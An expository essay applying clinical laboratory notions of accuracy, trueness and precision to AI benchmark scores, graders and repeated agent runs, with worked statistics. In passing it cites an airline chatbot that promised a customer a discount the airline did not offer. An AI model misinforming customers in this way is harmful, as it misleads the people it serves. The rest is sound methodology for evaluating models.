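# Accuracy and precision in AI benchmark results: how far the clinical laboratory's distinction applies

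## Accuracy and precision in the clinical laboratory

Accuracy and precision are separate properties of a measurement. A measurement is accurate if it is close to the true value. Measurements are precise if repeating them gives nearly the same number each time, whether or not that number is right. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high every morning is precise but inaccurate. Clinical laboratories, which measure substances such as glucose and albumin in patients' blood, check the two properties separately. They do this because either kind of error can lead to the wrong treatment, and because laboratories correct them in different ways.

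AI developers also publish measurements, the most familiar being the benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. The same model often gets a different score when someone runs it again on the same questions, and auditors sometimes find that the answers recorded as correct are wrong. These problems look much like imprecision and inaccuracy in the laboratory. How far the likeness goes depends on the laboratory definitions of precision and accuracy, which are narrower than the everyday meanings.

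### The error model

One can write any laboratory result as a sum:

result = true value + bias + random error

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the laboratory repeats the measurement. If the solution used to set an analyser's scale is weaker than labelled, every later reading will be too high by a similar proportion. Random error is the part that changes unpredictably from one repeat to the next. It can come from slight differences in sample volume, small changes in temperature, or noise in the light detector.

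The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) gives the standard definitions in its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (metrology is the science of measurement). It divides measurement error into two parts. Random error is the difference between a single result and the average that infinitely many repeats would give, and systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value. JCGM uses "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, while the other main authority, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), uses it for the systematic difference itself. The difference in usage matters little in practice, because a laboratory can only estimate the systematic error.

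JCGM treats the true value as unknowable, even in principle. Laboratories therefore use an accepted reference value in its place. According to ISO, this value may come from scientific theory, the experimental work of a national or international organisation, or a consensus reached through collaborative experiments. If none of these is available, laboratories may use the mean of a specified population of measurements. That mean may be unreliable, because any error shared by all the measurements will also be in the reference value.

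### What the terms mean

In JCGM's vocabulary, accuracy is the closeness of a single measured value to a true value of the measurand, the quantity intended to be measured. A result can be inaccurate because the procedure is biased, because this particular reading fell far from the average, or both. JCGM does not treat accuracy as a quantity. One measurement can be called more accurate than another if its error is smaller, but "an accuracy of 97" has no meaning in this vocabulary.

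JCGM defines trueness as the closeness of "the average of an infinite number of replicate measured quantity values" to a reference value. Random errors cancel out over infinitely many repeats, so trueness depends only on systematic error. Bias is its numerical measure, and a larger bias means poorer trueness. The term "trueness" is fairly recent. According to ISO, "accuracy" once covered only what is now called trueness, until it became clear that many people took it to mean the total displacement of a result, including the random part. "Bias" was the established statistical term, but some doctors and lawyers objected to it, so ISO coined "trueness" as a positive term.

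Precision is the closeness of repeated results to one another under conditions that the laboratory must specify. It does not depend on how close the results are to the true value. Laboratories usually express it as imprecision, using a standard deviation (SD) or a coefficient of variation (the SD divided by the mean). A larger SD means lower precision.

The conditions matter because the same analyser can look very precise over one morning and much less precise over a year. JCGM distinguishes three sets of conditions. Laboratories have their own names for these, and Sten Westgard, who writes on laboratory quality control, gives some of them in a blog post, *A Pet Peeve about Precision*.

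| Condition | What stays the same | What may change | Common laboratory name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Procedure, operators, instrument, operating conditions, place; repeats follow within a short time | Nothing deliberately | Within-run imprecision |
| Intermediate precision | Procedure and place | Day, operator, instrument, calibration | Total imprecision |
| Reproducibility | The sample, or a similar one | Place, operators, instruments | Between-laboratory variation |

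ISO and JCGM define reproducibility slightly differently. ISO requires all laboratories to use the same method, whereas JCGM allows different procedures if the specification states what changed and what did not.

Westgard complains that many validation studies presented at a large laboratory convention report only within-run imprecision, estimated from 10 to 20 measurements in one run. A study of total imprecision might take two runs a day for 20 days, so it includes the changes of shift, reagent and operating conditions that a working laboratory routinely meets. Within-run figures miss these changes and are therefore often very optimistic. Westgard accepts them as grounds for rejecting a method but not for approving one, since a method that is too noisy within a single run will hardly improve in routine service.

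There is a further complication, which will matter for AI. Whether an error counts as bias or as random error depends on the conditions one has in mind. Suppose that fifty laboratories use the same method and each has set its analyser's scale slightly wrong in its own way. Inside any one laboratory the mistake is constant, so it is bias. Across all fifty, the mistakes differ from place to place and show up as scatter. Coskun, in *Are Your Laboratory Data Reproducible?*, describes the change in these terms: bias is plainest under repeatability conditions and behaves like a random variable under reproducibility conditions. ISO handles it by dividing the bias in two, which gives a longer version of the sum:

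result = true value + bias of the method + laboratory's own component of bias + random error

Every laboratory that uses the method shares the method's bias, so comparing those laboratories with one another will not reveal it, however many take part.

### How laboratories actually talk

Everyday usage is looser. MedCalc's *Accuracy and Precision*, a help page from a maker of statistical software, puts accuracy and trueness under one heading and equates inaccuracy with bias, the older meaning that ISO gave up. It also extends "reproducibility" to measurements made on different days in the same laboratory, for which JCGM's term is "intermediate precision". Coskun confirms that people in the field often use these terms interchangeably.

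Laboratories also want a single figure for how wrong a result might be. MedCalc gives the usual formula, total error = |bias| + 2 × SD, and Coskun gives nearly the same one, with 1.96 in place of 2. Coskun calls the result "accuracy", although JCGM says accuracy has no numerical value. The formula is still useful if its result is read as close to the worst-case error rather than the typical error.

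### Two glucose analysers

Take a glucose control, a stable sample with a reference value of 100 mg/dL, and let two analysers measure it five times each.

Analyser A reads 106, 107, 106, 105 and 106. The mean is 106, so the estimated bias is +6. The deviations from the mean are 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of readings) gives 0.5. The SD is the square root of this, 0.7 mg/dL.

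Analyser B reads 94, 107, 99, 103 and 97. The mean is 100, so the estimated bias is zero. The squared deviations add up to 104, so the SD is 5.1 mg/dL.

Averaging improves B's result. If the readings are independent, the SD of an average of n readings is the SD of a single reading divided by √n. B's SD therefore falls to 2.3 mg/dL for five readings, 1.1 for twenty and 0.5 for a hundred, and its average approaches 100. Averaging a hundred readings also reduces A's SD, from 0.7 to 0.07 mg/dL, but A's average settles on 106, so more readings only make a wrong result look more certain.

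Which analyser is more accurate depends on the measure used. A's five readings miss the reference value by 6 mg/dL on average and B's by 4, so a typical reading from B is closer. The total error formula gives 7.4 for A and 10.2 for B, so A is safer for someone concerned about occasional large errors. This disagreement is a fair illustration of why JCGM declines to attach one number to accuracy.

Five readings also do not show that B is unbiased. With an SD of 5.1, the usual 95% interval for B's long-run average runs from about 94 to 106, so B's bias could be as large as A's. For A, the corresponding interval is roughly 105 to 107. Bias and precision are separate properties, but poor precision makes bias harder to detect, and *The Importance of Quality Assurance in Trace Analysis* accordingly calls the evaluation of precision a prerequisite to the evaluation of bias.

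The laboratory could easily correct A's fault by subtracting 6 from every reading, since JCGM allows a correction for a known systematic error. This works only if the bias is the same for every sample, and ISO notes that it can change with the concentration. The error may also change from one patient to the next.

### Albumin: good agreement on a wrong number

Doctors measure albumin, the most abundant protein in blood plasma, to assess patients with kidney disease, among other uses. Many laboratories measure it with bromocresol green, a dye that binds to albumin and changes colour. The alternative is an immunoassay, which uses antibodies. Luu's *Laboratory Data as a Potential Source of Bias in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* collects published figures on both. At about 35 g/L, results varied between laboratories by 3.2% for bromocresol green and by 4.2% and 5.7% for the two kinds of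 immunoassay, so the dye would be the better choice if agreement between laboratories were the only criterion.

The dye also overestimates albumin. Its mean bias against immunoassays ranged from 1.5% to 13.9%, and it was larger in patients with low albumin, for whom the result matters most. In nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder that causes protein loss through the urine, low albumin is associated with a higher risk of blood clots, and guidelines advise starting anticoagulants when albumin falls below 25 g/L. With a 13.9% bias, a patient whose albumin is 23 g/L would get a result of about 26 g/L and miss the treatment. Luu cites a calculation that using the dye could leave 21% to 59% of patients with nephrotic syndrome and membranous nephropathy, one of its causes, without the appropriate anticoagulant.

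Subtracting a constant would not correct the dye method, because its results in individual patients differed from those of other methods by anything from 0.2 to 11 g/L. The reference value here is also just the result of another method, the immunoassay, and laboratories agree less well on immunoassay results than on dye results. The two methods disagree systematically, but the disagreement can be called the dye's bias only if the immunoassay is accepted as closer to the true value, as it is in these comparisons.

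### Calibration, controls and outside checks

A laboratory calibrates an instrument by measuring materials of known value and recording the signal that each one produces. It then uses the relation between signal and value to convert the signal from a patient's sample into a concentration. JCGM distinguishes calibration from adjustment, which means changing the instrument so that it reads correctly, but laboratory staff usually use "calibration" to cover both. Control material is a stable sample that the laboratory measures repeatedly to check whether the procedure has drifted or become noisier. In external quality assessment, also called proficiency testing, an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and evaluates the results by a common criterion (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022, *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*).

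Controls help monitor both precision and accuracy (in the sense of trueness), although the usual summary is that they monitor precision while calibration and outside checks maintain accuracy. If analyser A had read 100 on its control for months and then began to read 106, the daily control would reveal the shift in the mean well before any outside scheme did. The laboratory in *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance*, which served a long-running Iranian study of blood fats and glucose, used its controls for both purposes. It computed a monthly coefficient of variation from them and recalibrated the instrument when a control fell outside its limits.

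A control can show that the mean has moved, but it can show whether the mean was right to begin with only if it has an independently assigned value. JCGM gives the example of human serum with no assigned cholesterol value, which can be used only to check precision. If the laboratory had set the target for analyser A's control from A's own past readings, the target would be 106 and every day's results would look accurate. *The Importance of Quality Assurance in Trace Analysis* notes that a laboratory can evaluate both its precision and its bias on its own, but needs something from outside to evaluate bias objectively.

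Outside samples can mislead because manufacturers process them to keep them stable, and a processed sample may behave differently in an analyser from fresh patient serum. A material is commutable if it behaves like patient samples. The formal test is whether the results of two measurement procedures have the same relation for the material as for patient samples. If procedure X reads 5% above procedure Y on patients' blood but 12% above it on the material, the material is not commutable, and a bias that appears when measuring it may not exist for any patient. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data*, address this with surveys that include native human sera alongside the processed samples.

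### What happens in a benchmark run

A benchmark for a language model has three parts: a set of questions, an answer key and a grader. The questions may be anything from multiple-choice items to programming tasks. The answer key holds the answers recorded as correct or, for programming tasks, the tests that a correct program should pass. The grader compares each answer with the key, and may be a program that looks for matching text, a test suite, a person or another language model. A run is one pass of a model through all the questions under stated settings, and the score is the share of questions that the grader marks correct. A model marked correct on 150 of 200 questions scores 75%.

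If someone runs the model again with the same settings, the score may well be 73% or 76.5%. This is mainly because of how language models produce text, one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different final answer.

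The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose only two continuations are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At T = 1 they keep those values. At T = 0.5 they become about 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 about 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely continuation approaches 100%. Even then, the output can vary from run to run because of how computers round numbers.

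The laboratory definitions do not fit this procedure perfectly. ISO restricts its standard to methods that give results on a continuous scale, and marking an answer "correct" or "incorrect" does not. A score comes closer because the standard allows a single value calculated from a set of observations, although a score on 200 questions can take only 201 values. It seems reasonable to apply the terms to the score of a whole run and to be more careful about applying them to single answers.

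### Three words with two meanings

Machine learning had its own uses for "accuracy", "precision" and "calibration" before anyone compared benchmarks with blood tests.

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so a model that gets 30% of the questions right has an accuracy of 30%. In the laboratory's sense, accuracy describes how well the model was measured, and the measurement may be highly accurate if 30% is close to what the model's score ought to be. "Score" is the safer term for the share of correct answers.

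In machine learning, precision is the share of the items a system flags that are flagged correctly. If a program flags 50 X-rays as showing a tumour and 40 of them do, its precision is 80%. (Recall, which is usually reported alongside precision, is the share of all the real tumours that the program flagged.) If the program flags the same 50 X-rays every time it runs, its repeatability in the laboratory's sense is perfect, but its machine-learning precision is still 80%.

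In machine learning, calibration describes how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the questions to which it assigns 80% confidence. Unlike calibration in the laboratory, this does not involve reference material or adjusting a scale.

The JCGM's working group on measurement uncertainty held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025. One conclusion, according to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), was that metrology and AI need a shared terminology for AI.

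## Whether the model, the benchmark or the grader is the measuring instrument

When a laboratory tests blood, the analyser is the instrument, the blood is the sample, and a reading such as 106 mg/dL is the result. In a benchmark run, at least three things could count as the instrument. The model takes a question and produces an answer, the grader takes an answer and produces a verdict, and the benchmark as a whole, with its settings, takes a model and produces a score. "Accurate" and "precise" mean different things depending on which one is treated as the instrument.

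| | Model as instrument | Benchmark as instrument | Grader as instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | A question | A model | An answer |
| Result | The model's answer | The score | The verdict |
| Measurand | The correct answer to the question | The share of questions the model answers correctly in the long run | Whether the answer is correct |
| Reference value | The entry in the answer key | The average score over very many runs with an error-free key and grader | The verdict of careful experts |
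| Bias | A consistent error, such as estimates that are always 10% too high | A consistent gap between the average score and the reference value | A consistent tilt, such as favouring long answers |
| A repeat | Asking the same question again | Running the model through the whole benchmark again | Grading the same answer again |

The model, the benchmark and the grader overlap, because the model's answer is the grader's sample and the grader is part of the benchmark. Errors can therefore pass from one to another, and random error in one can become bias in the next. For example, if a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the grader gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random, the grader will accept 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The expected score is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58%. It is below 60% because the grader has more right answers to reject than wrong answers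 to accept. The random errors in the verdicts have produced a bias of −2 points in the score, which extra runs will not remove.

### Three imagined models

A hypothetical benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The answer key has no errors, and the grader is a program that compares letters, so its grades are always correct and the same answer to a question always gets the same grade. Three very different models answer the questions.

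If a model answers every question wrongly and repeats the same answers on every run, it is perfectly repeatable but always wrong as an instrument for answering questions. Its score of 0% on each run is still an accurate measurement of the model, because the model answers none of the questions correctly.

Another model guesses afresh each time. Two of its answers to the same question agree only a quarter of the time, so it is a very imprecise instrument. Its expected score is 25%, with an SD of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 3.1 percentage points, and about 95% of runs will fall between 19% and 31%. A benchmark of 10,000 such questions would measure the model's expected score very precisely, with an SD of 0.4 points, although the model would be guessing exactly as before.

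The last model runs on software that forces it to be deterministic, so it scores 60% on every run, with the same 120 right answers and the same 80 wrong ones. The SD of its score is zero. This assumes an error-free key. If the key is instead wrong on 10 of those 80 questions and the model is right, the score should have been 65%, and every run is 5 points too low even though the SD is zero.

The zero SD also doesn't show how the model would do on other questions. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of 60% as an estimate for the whole pool is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, and repeating the run doesn't reduce it. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two measurands separate names. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy"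 is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Both terms use "accuracy" in the machine-learning sense. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

NIST also divides the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The guessing model's variation is all inconsistency on the same question, while the deterministic model's is all between questions.

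Machine learning's use of "accuracy" makes sense if the model is the instrument, because a high score means the model's results usually match the reference values. If the benchmark is the instrument, a score of 95% may be badly inaccurate, for example if the model saw the answers during training.

The appropriate view depends on what someone wants to know. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis is using the model as an instrument. Someone reading a table of published scores wants to learn about the models, so in that case the benchmark is the instrument and the models are the samples.

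### Benchmarks as instruments

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) of Google Research made an early proposal to treat benchmarks as measuring instruments. They pointed out that engineers report an instrument's precision and its resolution, the smallest change it can detect. AI researchers routinely compared two systems on a dataset without saying whether the dataset could detect the difference between them.

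Welty and colleagues used the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10, with at least 13 ratings per pair. Researchers score a system by the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the ranking by average human rating. The raters disagreed a good deal, with an average SD of 1.7 points per pair. Four published systems had correlations between 0.74 and 0.84 with the averages. When Welty and colleagues compared the systems with one rater at a time, the mean correlations were between 0.50 and 0.56, with an SD across raters above 0.1. None of the six pairwise differences between systems was statistically significant, and Welty and colleagues concluded that WS353 could not be used to distinguish the four.

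That conclusion is probably too strong. Their test appears to treat the results for any two systems as independent, although both came from the same raters, and comparing the systems rater by rater would have been more sensitive. The systems also kept the same order on two newly collected sets of ratings. The repeats in this study were human ratings rather than model runs, so its "precision" mostly describes uncertainty in the answer key. Welty and colleagues did not compute accuracy. They followed JCGM in treating the true value as unknowable and objected to using the raters' average in its place.

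*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) examines repeated scores for the same natural language processing (NLP) system. It presents two sets of measurements in tables with the same layout. One is seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which ranged from 87.2 to 92 g. The other is eight scores, obtained by five teams, for a program that grades language learners' essays. The scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.732, with a coefficient of variation of 3.8% after correction for the small sample.

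Following JCGM, Belz treats repeatability and reproducibility as properties of measurements, rather than of objects or conclusions, that mean little unless the conditions are known. In her procedure, evaluators first repeat the measurement with all the listed conditions fixed and compute the coefficient of variation. They then change selected conditions and compute it again. The difference between the two figures estimates the effect of the changes. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for testing methods that advise people how to reverse an automated decision, uses the same corrected coefficient and a later version of Belz's approach.

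Most of the neck ring's weight loss came from a conservation treatment in 1991 that removed dirt and corrosion, so the ring itself had changed between weighings. Similarly, one of the five teams had rewritten the essay-grading program, and two others had averaged over ten random seeds in some of their tests. Part of the 3.8% may therefore reflect differences in what was measured rather than in the measurement. The same doubt arises whenever a company updates a model between two benchmark runs.

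In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) were concerned more with what benchmarks measure than with scatter in the results. They compared AI evaluation to early microscopy, when scientists built their own instruments, and called for a separate discipline of "model metrology" whose specialists would design tests for particular uses. They doubted that general benchmark results could have predicted, for example, that an airline's chatbot would promise a customer a discount the airline did not offer.

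They also observed that an answer key would score 100% on its own exam, though it has no intelligence. That score is an accurate and precise measurement of the share of correct answers. But it lacks construct validity, because it does not measure the ability the exam is said to measure, and repeating the exam would not reveal this.

Official bodies have since taken up the vocabulary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls such evaluations "a common measurement instrument". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current approaches to AI risk assessment generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers physical metrology suitable for hardware signals but suggests that measuring behaviour such as scheming may have more in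 common with psychometrics, the measurement of people's abilities and traits.

### Models as instruments

Medical researchers have often treated the model as the instrument, presumably because a clinic would use it as one. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* uses a design from factory quality control, the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several appraisers repeatedly measure the same parts with the same tool. Here ChatGPT was the tool, descriptions of simulated patients were the parts, and differently worded prompts were the appraisers.

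Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, made a similar choice on a larger scale. They put 608 medical cases to three models with five prompts, and ran each combination 100 times. They defined repeatability as agreement between runs with the same prompt, and reproducibility as agreement across the five prompts. Neither correlated with how often the diagnoses were right. They adopted the US Food and Drug Administration's draft definition of reproducibility, which requires only "different, pre-specified conditions". Since a single team did all the runs, laboratories would probably consider agreement across the prompts closer to intermediate precision.

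"Reproducibility" has another meaning in gauge studies. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) explains that ISO's reproducibility variance adds the variance between laboratories to the variance of repeats within a laboratory, whereas in gauge studies the term covers only the "between" part. If repeats have an SD of 3 and the differences between laboratories have an SD of 4, the reproducibility SD is √(9 + 16) = 5 under ISO's definition and 4 in a gauge study.

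A more basic problem is that many benchmark answers are categories rather than quantities. JCGM calls a property of this kind, such as a blood group, a nominal property. Blood groups A and B have no average, so neither trueness, which is defined by an average, nor an SD can apply. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, note that JCGM's vocabulary does not define uncertainty for nominal properties. Their solution, developed at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, is to give a probability for every category. If the same idea is applied to repeated answers, the guessing model has 25% on each option and the model with fixed wrong answers has 100% on a single wrong option. These probabilities show how much the answers vary, but the answer key is still needed to check whether they are right.

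The usual definitions work better when a model returns a number. *Internal Consistency Does Not Validate an LLM-Assisted Nutrition Pipeline* examines a system that estimates the nutritional content of meals from written descriptions. The system's energy figures agreed almost perfectly with its figures for fat, protein and carbohydrate in the same record. But its repeatability was poor, because it often returned a different number when the same description came up again.

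### Graders as instruments

In many coding benchmarks, the grader is a test suite. *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation* (Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues, 2021) compares two test suites by using both to grade each of 74 programs written by professional programmers. The suites were built for the same requirements, one by the designers' own judgement and the other by a formal method. Each suite gives a percentage, and running it again on the same code gives the same percentage, so the repeatability SD was zero.

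The two suites nevertheless disagreed by 33 points on average, with the informal one usually giving the higher figure. The gap varied from program to program, with an SD of 29 points. By the usual two-SD rule, the informal suite's result for a given program could be anything from 25 points lower to 91 points higher than the formal suite's. The usual checks did not reveal this disagreement, since both suites exercised nearly all the code in a correct program. The suites disagreed partly because the informal one tested some requirements several times, so one fault could make many tests fail.

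Dieste and colleagues also calculated an intermediate precision of 31 points, treating a change of suite as a change of conditions. That figure includes the average gap of 33 points, which would be a constant error for anyone who used only one suite. As with the fifty laboratories, the bias of each instrument becomes part of the scatter when several are compared. Dieste and colleagues suggest estimating a single suite's bias by running it on reference programs of known quality, such as one that meets every requirement and one that meets none.

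When the grader is a language model, even its repeatability needs checking. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first tests whether a model judge's ratings stay consistent when the wording of the prompt changes. It then compares only the judges that pass with human ratings. Clinical laboratories follow the same order, checking precision before bias.

Evaluators often use a panel of model judges and take the majority verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts the gauge study to such panels. For judges choosing between two answers, its statistical model separates the panel's shared preference from each judge's own leaning and from the effect of changes such as swapping the order of the answers. The shared preference is only a consensus, and judges with overlapping training data may agree for the same wrong reason,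 much as laboratories that use the same method share its bias. The method can detect some of these cases even when the correct verdicts are unknown, for instance when a preference changes with the order of the answers. Measuring the panel's bias would still require verdicts from outside it.

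## Right answers and repeatable answers from the same model

A glucose analyser's bias and noise can vary independently. When a model's answers can only be right or wrong, the two are linked, because how often the model is right on a question also determines how much its results on that question vary.

### The variance of a right-or-wrong result

Suppose that a model has a chance p of answering a particular question correctly, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average over very many tries is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance (the square of the SD) is

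p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variance peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It falls to 0.16 at p = 0.8, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 1, so a model that is always right is necessarily repeatable. The variance of a right-or-wrong result can't be reduced without changing p, whereas an engineer could reduce a glucose analyser's SD by fitting a quieter light detector and leave the mean at 100.

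The same number fixes the bias. The reference value is 1, since the correct result is a right answer every time, so the bias is p − 1. The average squared error combines the two kinds of error:

bias² + variance = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

For a model that is right on four tries in five (p = 0.8), squared bias contributes 0.04 to the mean squared error and random error contributes 0.16. For a model that is right on one try in five (p = 0.2), squared bias contributes 0.64 but random error still contributes 0.16, so the two models are equally repeatable.

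### Laboratory tests that report only positive or negative

Many laboratory tests have only two results as well. Laboratories describe a rapid virus test with two figures instead of an SD. Its sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. A broken test that always turns positive is perfectly repeatable and has a sensitivity of 100%, but its specificity is 0%.

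Sensitivity and specificity are averages over people, so they don't show whether the same person would get the same result twice. A test with a sensitivity of 80% might miss a different fifth of the infected people each time, so repeating it would catch most of those missed the first time. Or it might always miss the same fifth, perhaps because they carry a variant of the virus that the test cannot detect, and repeating it would miss them again.

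Repeatability matters most near the cut-off, the concentration at which a test switches from negative to positive. Samples far from the cut-off practically always give the same result, but a sample at the cut-off may test positive on one try and negative on the next. Laboratories can measure samples near the cut-off many times to find the concentrations that test positive on 5%, 50% and 95% of tries. The closer the 5% and 95% concentrations are to each other, the more precise the test is.

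A question's difficulty for a model resembles a sample's distance from the cut-off. The model consistently gets easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, but its results vary on those in between. The resemblance is loose because a laboratory can dilute a sample to any concentration, while nobody can set a question's difficulty that finely.

### The same verdict is not always the same answer

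Two tries at a question can get the same verdict (both right or both wrong) even when the answers differ. Two answers from the model that guesses among four options match only 25% of the time, but their verdicts match 62.5% of the time, because both are right with probability 1/16 and both are wrong with probability 9/16. If the question instead asks for a number, a model might give a different wrong number on every try, so its verdicts would always match even though its answers never did.

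If the grader always gives identical answers the same verdict, verdicts agree at least as often as answers do. With only two options, the two rates are equal because there is only one wrong answer.

*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave language models two-way choices about invented words and compared their answers with those of human participants. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same answer on all three tries for 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in the other. Random guessing would give 25%. These figures may not measure repeatability alone. The most consistent model, Minerva-7B, reached only 49% to 58%, although its settings were deterministic and identical input should have produced identical output. Something, such as the order of the two options, may have changed between tries.

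The difference between verdicts and answers matters in practice because a user who doesn't know the right answer can see whether repeated answers agree, but can't see the verdicts. It also matters when taking a vote among several tries, because the effect of the vote depends on whether the wrong answers agree with one another, as the next example shows.

### Two models that both score 80%

Model A has an 80% chance of being right on each question. Model B is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have an expected score of 80%, and a single run is not enough to distinguish them.

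Evaluators use two measures to separate right answers from repeatable ones. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent tries at a question succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over questions. For a single question with success chance p, they are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
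| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Majority vote of five tries | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The relevant measure depends on the use. A programmer with a good test suite can let a model try five times and keep whichever program passes, so pass@5 is the relevant figure, and A is almost perfect by that measure. If five customers bring the same request to an airline's chatbot and all of them need the right answer, pass^5 is the relevant figure, and B is much better.

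By the variance formula, the variance of the results across all questions and tries is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. In NIST's division, all of A's variance comes from inconsistent results on the same question, and all of B's comes from differences between questions. On a single question, the success rate determines the variance, but over a whole benchmark it determines only the total, which can be divided between these two sources in any proportion. Repeated tries therefore add information that the score lacks. Two runs would distinguish these models, because A's results would match on only 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²) and B's on all of them. A's score would also vary somewhat from run to run.

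Now suppose that a user asks each question five times and takes the majority answer. If right answers win whenever there are at least three of them, A's chance of ending up with the right answer is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

For B it is still 0.80, because when B is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer all five times. A could do even better if the most common answer wins without a majority. If A's wrong answers all differ, two right answers out of five are enough, and the chance rises to 0.99.

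Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model has p = 0.4 on a question and gives the same wrong answer on all its other tries, the right answer wins a vote of five only 32% of the time, and with more votes the chance approaches zero. Voting removes only random error, so the result settles on the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. Averaging more readings from a biased glucose analyser likewise settles on a wrong value.

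To estimate pass^k, evaluators usually make somewhat more than k tries and calculate the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain only successes. With four successes in five tries, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Real models fall between A and B. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, in which agents that succeeded on 60% of single tries could be consistent on only 25% of tasks over several tries. If an agent had a 60% chance of success on each try at every task, it would succeed every time on 22% of tasks after three tries and under 2% after eight. If it always succeeded on 60% of tasks and always failed on the rest, the share would stay at 60% for any number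 of tries.

### Repeating identical tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, applied repeated tries to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton University team tested the models as agents, which take many steps and use tools such as web browsers and databases. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, calculation or reading files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (There were originally 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.)

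Each model attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, so that the remaining variation would come from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so the team ran them at their defaults.

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues computed an outcome consistency of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five tries that succeeded. This equals 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25, where p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance and 0.25 is its largest possible value. A task with five successes or none gets 1, one with four or one gets 0.36, and one with three or two gets 0.04. Their example is an airline agent that grants a refund on three tries and refuses it on two, for the same request under the same policy.

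With very many tries, model A would get 0.36 on this measure and B would get 1. With only five tries, A's score would average higher, at 0.49, because all five sometimes succeed by luck. An agent that succeeded or failed on the toss of a coin would average 0.2 with five tries, instead of the zero it would get with very many.

The team corrected the measure after readers found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper. An older formula, on a methodology page from Princeton University, divides the variance by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the task's success rate. This is the only variance that a right-or-wrong result can have at that rate, though the page describes it as the maximum. With five tries, the page's version of the variance is always 1.25 times p̂(1 − p̂), so the formula gives the same value to tasks with one, two, three or four successes and can only distinguish them from tasks with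 none or five.

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low across all the models, and that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so every time. The study's later leaderboard shows that an agent's score is a poor guide to its consistency. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, agents that score 12.9% and 79.2% both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, while one that scores 62.8% has only 0.60. The airline tasks gave similar results. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports a score of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.76, which comes mostly from tasks the model reliably failed.

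Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of the score, but consistency is not fully independent of it, because an agent with a score of P cannot have an average consistency below (2P − 1)². The minimum is 0.55 for the agent that scores 12.9% and 0.34 for the agent that scores 79.2%. A good part of the weaker agent's 0.84 consistency therefore comes from failing nearly everything.

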